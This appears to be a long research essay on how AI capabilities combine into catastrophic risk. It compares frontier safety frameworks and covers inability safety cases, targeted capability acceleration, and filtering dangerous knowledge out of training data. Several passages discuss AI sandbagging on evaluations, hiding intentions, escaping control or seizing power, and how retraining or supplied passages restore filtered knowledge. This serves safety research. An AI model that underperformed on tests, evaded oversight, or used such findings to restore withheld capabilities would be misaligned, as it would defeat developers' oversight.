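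AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, doubts that this effect often causes large jumps. The effect should occur whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare in the history of technology. People can also start using a new technology before it can replace the whole process, by using it for the parts it does well and doing the rest themselves.

This reply is convincing for research and for some kinds of misuse, where people can fill the AI's gaps and its effects grow gradually as it takes over more of the work. It is less convincing for an AI that acts against everyone. Such an AI may do little damage until it closes the last gap itself, so a sudden jump is most likely in this case.

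How sudden the jump is depends on why the last skill lagged. If developers neglected it because nobody wanted it, a single training effort might raise it from 2 to 6 within months, and an evaluator who tested the system before that effort would see a wide margin of safety. If it lagged because it is hard to train, it will probably rise slowly, and developers can watch it approach the threshold. Two systems with identical profiles could therefore become dangerous at very different times, though an AI that is already excellent at research might speed up either process.

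## Which rule do safety thresholds assume?

AI developers have to decide which systems need extra safeguards before anyone has settled how dangerous skills combine. Most large developers explain how they decide in a published document, usually called a frontier safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks. They all use capability thresholds, which are levels at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

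The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic roughly follow the formula for several routes to catastrophe. They require safeguards once a model has all the abilities needed for any one route, and most routes need several abilities at once.

### One domain is enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each domain has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase a danger that already exists, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. The framework uses an any-one rule across domains, so a model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs the cybersecurity safeguards, however weak it is at biology.

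Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the same rule, with separate thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, and lists safeguards for each.

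The companies apply the same rule to different lists of requirements. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI now handles persuasion through other policies. Google DeepMind tracks manipulation, although it calls its threshold exploratory. A system whose only outstanding skill was persuasion might therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but none at OpenAI.

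None of these thresholds adds up a model's levels across domains. A model just below High in all three of OpenAI's domains crosses no threshold, although under an additive rule it might be more dangerous than a model just above High in one domain and very weak in the others. OpenAI does warn that one combination, hacking skill and the ability to carry out long plans without human direction, could let a model get past monitoring and undermine OpenAI's management of every other risk. But OpenAI studies long-range autonomy only as a research topic, with no High or Critical threshold.

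### Several abilities inside one threshold

Google DeepMind comes closest to stating the combined rule. It looks for the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and defines its critical levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause that harm. A model needs the whole set to follow a path, which is a weakest-link requirement, but any one path is enough.

Some thresholds list alternatives, and some combine several properties.

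| Threshold | What is enough to cross it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, **or** planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, stealth and situational awareness | Understanding its own situation **and** getting around basic oversight, well enough that it might seriously undermine human control |
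| Anthropic, misaligned AI | People rely heavily on the AI **and** it has wide access to sensitive assets **and** it has moderate abilities to act autonomously and deceive |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, **or** roughly doubling the pace of AI progress |

Two of the properties in Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, reliance and access, aren't skills. An AI could cross this threshold without any further training if a company gave it more access.

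Thresholds also differ in whether the AI has to do the whole task itself. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to automate either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. Suppose an operation takes ten days, and an AI does nine days' worth of the work almost instantly while a person does the rest. By Amdahl's law, the attackers work about ten times as fast, but the AI hasn't automated the operation. A threshold that requires full automation can therefore come too late if people are willing to do the remaining work.

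Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds by *uplift*, which is how much more harm people could do with the AI than without generative AI. An uplift threshold can catch a model that is moderately good at everything, even if it doesn't complete any step of an attack by itself. If attackers have a 50% chance of success at each of five independent steps, their whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. If the AI raises each chance to 60%, the plan succeeds about 8% of the time, or about 2.5 times as often.

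Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and lacks only the kind of expertise that a few hundred specialists in the world have. An AI crosses the threshold if it can supply that expertise, so that the team can complete the whole process. The weakest-link rule applies to the team, so the AI needs only the one ability the team is missing.

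### How OpenAI applied its rule to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied the highest of these levels in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI therefore treated a threshold that Astra might have crossed much like one it had crossed.

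On 1 September, after more tests, the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped Astra can, without human direction, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them.

That description matches the first alternative in OpenAI's definition, and meeting one alternative is enough. This may have made the decision easier than if OpenAI had required a complete attack against active defenders. Finding and exploiting flaws doesn't require a model to stay hidden from a capable security team, and in Irregular's tests Astra had barely improved on its predecessor at evasion.

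OpenAI broadly released Astra on 3 September even though the model had crossed a single threshold, but at first allowed only a group of testers to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. It planned to give more defenders access later through its Daybreak Blue programme. Under an any-one rule, crossing one threshold can therefore trigger safeguards without blocking the model's release. How much the rule limits a system's usefulness depends on how well the developer can restrict the dangerous skill while leaving the others available.

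The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt development of any model at the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was still rewriting it in August 2026, when Astra was close to the threshold. Much of what the company would have to do at that point was still unsettled.

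### Arguing that a system is safe because it lacks a skill

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four arguments that a developer can make in a safety case. The first is *inability*, the argument that the system can't cause the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses this argument for misuse. The company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and a model that lacks the ones a harm requires needs no safeguards against that harm. Under the current framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds poses an acceptable risk.

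If completing any one of several routes is enough for danger, a developer who claims that a system is safe has to find a gap on every route, though one missing skill is enough to block each route. If there are six routes and the developer is 95% sure of a gap on each, the chance that all six claims are right is about 74%, assuming the errors are independent. A single gap that blocks all six routes, such as very poor planning, avoids the need for six separate claims, but then the whole case fails if the developer is wrong about planning.

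The argument depends on three claims.

The assumption that every route to harm needs the missing skill is easier to defend for a narrow harm than for catastrophe in general. Google DeepMind works from the main *foreseeable* paths to harm, and OpenAI tracks a capability only if somebody can identify a plausible path from it to severe harm. These are sensible ways to choose what to test, but they can't rule out a path nobody has thought of.

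**The test drew out the system's real ability.** OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what people might later get out of the model. Google DeepMind also allows for others putting in much more effort than its own testers, and sets alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level.

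A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model succeeds at a necessary task 10% of the time, an evaluator who makes ten independent attempts has about a 35% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 50 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's approach is to find a testing method that overcomes this, or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

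A skill the AI lacks limits the danger only if nobody else supplies it, and the frameworks specify who might be using the AI. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices with a basic technical background, while one of the alternative criteria for its Critical threshold concerns experts. A model that can't help a novice finish a weapon might still help an expert who lacks only one piece of knowledge.

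Other AI systems complicate this claim. Google DeepMind may judge a release less risky if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, because the release then adds little. That is reasonable if the models have the same strengths, but a public model with different strengths could make the release more dangerous by supplying a capability the new model lacks.

Even a sound inability case holds only for a limited time. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually, which would give developers time to test and respond. But a neglected skill could improve suddenly once developers train it. Better supporting software can also make up for a missing skill without any change to the model.

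Anthropic expects safety cases about sabotage by a misaligned AI to rely less on the AI's limitations over time. Early cases may rely heavily on them, because the risk is then merely plausible. Later cases would combine several kinds of evidence, including limits on what the AI can access, monitoring, and signs that it isn't inclined to deceive. They could still argue that the AI can't commit sabotage without anyone noticing. That argument requires the AI to lack only one skill, but a developer would have to measure that skill in a system that might be good at hiding it.

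### Which mistake is worse?

System B is excellent at experiment work and poor at persuasion and hacking. If a developer treats it as safe because of its weaknesses, but one of its strengths is enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer will remove safeguards or give the system more access when it should do the opposite. If the developer assumes one strength is enough when the harm requires every skill, it will restrict a useful system unnecessarily.

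Let p be the chance that one of B's strengths is enough on its own, and suppose that wrongly trusting B is 50 times as bad as wrongly restricting it. Restricting B is then the better choice if 50p > 1 − p, or p is above about 2%. Few people could be 98% confident that none of B's strengths is enough on its own, so this argument favours the any-one rule.

However, needless restrictions can make the world less safe. If B would have done alignment research that later systems need, restricting it could do far more harm. If wrongly trusting B is only five times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the dividing line rises to about 17%. Restrictions can also be mild or severe. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. That is a much smaller burden than halting development.

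The downside also depends on what other developers do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasons that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. A rule that would be sensible for everyone to follow may therefore have serious drawbacks for a company that follows it alone.

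False reassurance is less dangerous when the mistake can be undone. The commentary on OpenAI's framework treats misuse of a model available only through the company's servers as relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. Withdrawing it doesn't help once someone has published or stolen the weights. It also doesn't help against an AI that behaves well until it can escape, since there might be no small incident to learn from. The weakest-link rule is more plausible for escape than for misuse, but a mistake about escape is harder to undo.

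People who study AI risk disagree about jaggedness for the same reason. Some expect catastrophe to be less likely if advanced AI is more jagged, although they worry more if it is especially good at coding or AI research. Others answer that an AI needs only one superhuman ability sufficient for victory, such as persuasion or hacking, and could reach it sooner if it didn't have to be good at everything else.

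Another reply is that nobody knows exactly which skills would make an AI dangerous, so requirements that look joint may really be alternatives, or the reverse. If they are alternatives, low scores in supposedly critical skills will lead evaluators to trust a dangerous system. If they are joint, AI may be safe only because it lacks a skill that nobody has thought to measure, and it could acquire that skill without any change in the test results that companies rely on.

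## Can the region be widened by advancing or withholding single capabilities?

Developers have some control over an AI system's capability profile because they choose its training data, the tasks it practises and when training stops. They could try to place a system in the region by advancing skills it lacks for research or withholding skills that a catastrophe would require. The best skill to advance or withhold depends on how skills combine.

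| Rule | To make a system useful | To keep it manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Raise the lowest skill that research needs | Hold one skill that danger needs below its threshold |
| Additive | Raise the skill that adds the most usefulness per unit of danger | Hold back the skills that add the most danger per unit of usefulness |
| Any-one | Raise one skill above its threshold | Hold every skill on the danger list below its threshold |

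Suppose a system scores 9 for experiment work, 4 for research judgement, and 2 each for persuasion and network intrusion, and every threshold is 6. Raising its judgement to 6 makes it useful for research. If danger depends on the weakest of the four skills, it stays at 2. If danger depends on their average, it rises from 4.25 to 4.75, still below the threshold. But if any one skill is enough for danger, the system was already dangerous because it scored 9 for experiment work, and the developer would have to reduce a skill that makes it useful.

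If there are several routes to catastrophe, a developer has to withhold at least one skill from each. In the earlier example, people could carry out an attack with an AI that is good at biology and teaching, and an AI could escape control by combining planning with either hacking or persuasion. Withholding biology and planning blocks all three routes. If research needs planning, the developer has to withhold both hacking and persuasion in its place. Withholding biology is better than withholding teaching, because an AI that explains things badly would also explain its research badly.

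### Advancing the skills that safety work lacks

Redwood Research wants AI to be able to automate safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones. To achieve this, Redwood would improve the skills on its list of requirements that developers are likely to neglect, mainly conceptual research, sound judgement and strategic decisions.

Redwood Research thinks a takeover before AI can fully automate safety work is possible but unlikely. It thinks a more likely problem is that one weak skill delays that automation, and developers respond by training AI that is more capable in general. Such an AI would be more likely to hide bad intentions successfully, particularly if it were better at reasoning in ways that people can't read. Improving the weak skill directly would let people rely on a less capable system and give that system more time to work before other dangers arrive.

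Redwood Research is mainly thinking of a full handover to AI, which is outside the band. But better judgement would also make an AI under human control more useful, because its users would have to make up for fewer of its weaknesses.

Companies already have strong reasons to make AI better at coding and AI research, where results are quick to check and sell well. They have less reason to improve its reasoning on questions where feedback is poor. Redwood Research adds that a company might avoid training an AI with very good judgement, because the AI might tell its staff that the company is being reckless. But customers also want help with work that is hard to check, so methods that companies develop for them might also help with safety work.

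Redwood Research suggests training judgement first on tasks that need it but are easy to score, such as forecasting, or games in which the player doesn't know the rules for certain. Developers could also pay experts for examples and feedback, or try many kinds of training and expand the ones that measurably improve the target skill. Testing is harder, because a conceptual question may have no agreed answer. Developers could test whether an AI can reproduce unpublished research, such as some of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work.

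Strategic judgement is hard to advance safely because an AI would also need it to escape control. If poor planning is what blocks every route to escape, a developer who fixes it to help research also removes that protection. Philosophical skill looks safer to advance, since an AI could probably seize power without being able to settle hard questions in philosophy. The best skills to advance are those an AI needs for research but not for escaping control or seizing power, and the research skill it is weakest at may not be one of them.

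### What is one extreme skill worth?

Redwood Research also suggests making some narrow, useful skills extremely superhuman. For example, a team whose safety research relies on mathematical proofs might want an AI that is far better than any person at proofs and the relevant mathematics. This could speed up the work a lot while adding less risk than a general improvement would.

If one skill were advanced alone, another would soon become the bottleneck, as Redwood Research points out. Suppose proofs take up 30% of the time on a project. By Amdahl's law, an AI that is ten times as fast at proofs makes the whole project 1.37 times as fast, and one that is infinitely fast makes it 1.43 times as fast. Beyond a tenfold speed-up on proofs, almost all further gains have to come from speeding up the rest of the project.

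Researchers can get more from an AI's skill at proving theorems by choosing projects that consist mostly of proofs, but this helps only if some of those projects are valuable safety research. The ability to prove any theorem doesn't include the ability to judge whether the theorem describes a real AI system.

A spike in a skill that isn't on the danger list adds no danger under any of the rules. Proving theorems isn't among the capabilities for which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set thresholds, but training on proofs might improve skills that are. Redwood Research has a different concern, that a narrowly superhuman AI may be harder to supervise in training.

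### Would this speed up danger as well?

Critics of targeted acceleration object that the same weaknesses hold back AI research in general. AI systems are unreliable on tasks without a clear right answer, and fixing that would help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Redwood Research accepts that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, but in most circumstances it doesn't recommend improving AI's general usefulness, partly because that would clearly speed up AI progress.

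How much acceleration is too much depends on how much AI helps. Suppose AI will become useful for alignment research in four years and dangerous in five. Suppose also that people alone make one unit of progress a year, and that useful AI raises this to five. They will make nine units of progress before AI becomes dangerous. Now suppose a special effort makes AI useful a year earlier.

| When AI becomes dangerous | Progress before then |
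|---|---|
| 5 years (no side effect) | 13 units |
| 4.7 years | 11.5 units |
| 4.2 years | 9 units |
| 3.8 years | 7 units |

The effort is worthwhile if it brings danger forward by less than 0.8 years. If useful AI only doubled the pace of research, the limit would be half a year. Every month of acceleration leaves less time for work that AI can't speed up. Critics' examples include campaigning for a pause in AI development and building technology to verify that countries comply with it.

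Critics also object that training an AI in one skill may improve others. They point out that training language models on logic puzzles has improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests. An AI that practises philosophy might get better at every kind of messy reasoning, and other developers could copy the training method for their own purposes.

Redwood Research's plan depends on some of this spillover, because forecasting practice helps little unless it improves judgement on questions that nobody can score. The skill has to spread to safety work but not, or not as much, to planning an escape, and nobody has shown that developers can control this. Supporters of the plan answer that the spillover would be only partial, since an AI that wants to deceive its developers also has to hide its reasoning from them, and getting better at philosophy wouldn't necessarily help with that. So at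 the same level of conceptual skill, an AI that got there through special training should be less capable of deception than one that became more capable in general.

That reply works only if the developer uses the improvement to stop at a weaker system. A developer that keeps training until a fixed date, whatever its AI can do, ends up with a system that has the extra conceptual skill and all the general capability as well.

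Critics also doubt that a lack of skill is holding back automated alignment research. People must trust an AI to rely on its conceptual work, and current systems still flatter users and break their developers' rules. If larger models will pick up the skills anyway, effort might be better spent on making them trustworthy. Redwood Research agrees that trustworthiness is essential and treats it as a separate requirement. But it argues that the skills may not arrive in time by themselves, since companies have little reason to train models in them.

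Inside the region, people check the AI's work, so better judgement in the AI helps them only if it leaves fewer mistakes to find or makes the results easier to check.

Some supporters of acceleration think that conceptual reasoning would be fairly easy to improve because companies have ignored it, but that their own work would hardly affect the overall pace of AI because companies already spend so much on AI. These claims can't both be true if conceptual reasoning is also a bottleneck for AI research, but they can be if it matters much more for safety than for other research.

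### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers usually try to suppress a dangerous capability after an AI has acquired it, for instance by training the AI to refuse certain requests. Someone with a copy of the model can often undo this with a little more training. Developers can instead remove the relevant text from the training data, so that the model never learns the material.

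O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They tried to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. In one version, the team removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set. In another, an AI classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

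When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on questions about the hazardous biology. The team found no loss in unrelated abilities. However, they tested knowledge with exam-style questions, which is much easier than testing whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. The unfiltered model also got only about half the questions right on the standard version of the exam, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove.

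Filtering whole documents also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered single *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving the closely related field of biology. Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, and the best of these did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

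The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology but no worse at other subjects. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger systems. A model with little medical knowledge can still learn how to respond to medical questions. After the same training in refusing medical questions, models trained on text with the medical tokens replaced refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.

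Both studies withheld knowledge that is fairly easy to separate from other knowledge. Hacking skill would probably be harder to withhold, because an AI that is good at programming already knows much of what it needs to find flaws in software, even if it has never read about attacks. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a model's ability in a field without containing any knowledge of that field.

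Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, filtering wouldn't stop an AI from developing harmful goals, which Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI is meant to lack. Planning and persuasion probably can't be filtered out either, since human writing is full of examples of people making plans and changing each other's minds.

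Filtering is therefore better suited to preventing misuse, where attackers often lack expertise, than to preventing escape. But each field of dangerous knowledge needs its own filter, and none of these filters does much to stop an AI that plans to take control by hacking or manipulation.

### Can someone put the knowledge back?

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by training their filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards usually fail within several hundred. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and the team acknowledges that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

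The harder part for an attacker may be finding the right text. The data came from a project that spent over $200,000 on datasets and tests that were deliberately fairly harmless. Truly dangerous material might be much harder to collect, and O'Brien and colleagues don't know how much of it an attacker would need.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with *unlearning*, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Restoring an unlearned model to the level of an unfiltered one took about a thirteenth as much text as restoring their most resistant filtered model. As models get larger, filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones in the targeted knowledge, but restoring that knowledge takes a smaller share of the computing power used in the original training.

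An attacker may not need to retrain the model to get around the filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models could use it very well. A search engine or another AI could supply such a passage, just as one member of a team can fill a gap in another's knowledge.

This matters less if the information is easy to find, because an attacker could have read it without the AI, and more if the attacker can find the documents but needs help to understand them. The team also tried *circuit breaking*, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, and models with this defence mostly failed to use the passage. But none of the defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

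A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more options, because outsiders can't retrain it without the company's help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then have a more capable system than a stranger using the same model. That widens the region in practice, provided the company can tell trusted users from others and nobody steals the model.

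An AI could also restore a missing skill itself, as expected from the generator argument. Withholding knowledge then only delays this, unless developers also keep the AI from getting the computing power and data it would need.

### AI that knows little about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant considered withholding a much broader ability, that of representing what people want, approve of or think. They call such a representation a *human model*. They asked for more work on safe AI without human models, alongside the usual approaches, in which an AI learns human preferences.

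An AI that understands people can much more easily manipulate them, hide from them and predict their mistakes. A model of humans is therefore a candidate for the single skill that a developer could withhold under the weakest-link rule. Withholding it would make a secret, long-term takeover much harder, though an AI that knew nothing about people might still cause damage by hacking.

Withholding models of humans from an AI might also make its work easier to trust. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. People test it on invented cities, and its designs look good. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, its designs probably are good. If it also knows what people approve of, the designs may look good because it has learned to please them. Similarly, an exam score is weaker evidence of a student's knowledge if the student prepared by practising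 on past papers.

This argument applies directly to alignment research, where checking conceptual work is one of the hardest parts. Withholding a skill usually makes an AI somewhat less useful, but here the restriction might make the results more useful, because people could rely more on their own judgement of them.

Kumar and Garrabrant also list several difficulties. It isn't obvious how to use an AI that doesn't understand what people want, even if it is very good at proving theorems or designing molecules. People would have to describe each task precisely enough that the AI couldn't misread it, and such descriptions often leave out something important. Even tasks that seem unrelated to people carry some information about them. A transport system has to suit its passengers, and a puzzle reflects the habits of its designer. An AI that models people may also be better at many tasks.

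Critics of the idea think this last difficulty is decisive. The more an AI knows about what people want, the more useful it can be, so developers will build systems with human models unless they all agree not to or one is far enough ahead to ignore the competition. Defenders reply that the first powerful systems may need to do only a few limited tasks, for which it may be worth giving up some performance to avoid manipulation.

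The proposal is harder to carry out now than it was in 2019, because today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of information about how people think. Filtering that writing wouldn't be enough, since nearly all of it contains some information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop human models, but a developer who did this would give up the training data behind most recent progress.

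Alignment research also needs some understanding of people, because it aims to make AI do what they intend. An AI therefore needs human models both to be dangerous and to do parts of the research. An AI without them might still help with proofs, or with experiments that people have already designed and can score. It would be a poor choice for working out whether an instruction is ambiguous or how a future system might mislead its users.

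### Demand for the missing skill

Pressure from customers, staff and competitors limits how long a developer can keep a model weak at a skill. Few customers want instructions for making a virus more dangerous, so a company loses little business by leaving them out. But a great many people ask about medicine, which Rathi and Radford's experiments used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and a company that removed it would soon lose users to one that hadn't.

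Long-term planning is closer to medicine than to weapons, because companies want AI that can work for days without help, including on their own research. But it is also the skill that an AI trying to escape control is most likely to need. A developer could keep its research AI poor at planning and have people plan the projects. By Amdahl's law, the human planning would then limit how much the AI could speed up research, and competitors would still train the skill and sell it.

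Building separate versions of a model might reduce the usefulness lost by withholding capabilities. A company could offer customers a broadly capable model under strict monitoring, and give its alignment researchers a specialist model that lacks planning and persuasion but has wider access to their experiments. This wouldn't make the customers' model safer. The company would also have to prevent the specialist from consulting the general model, because the specialist could otherwise use the general model's planning skill.
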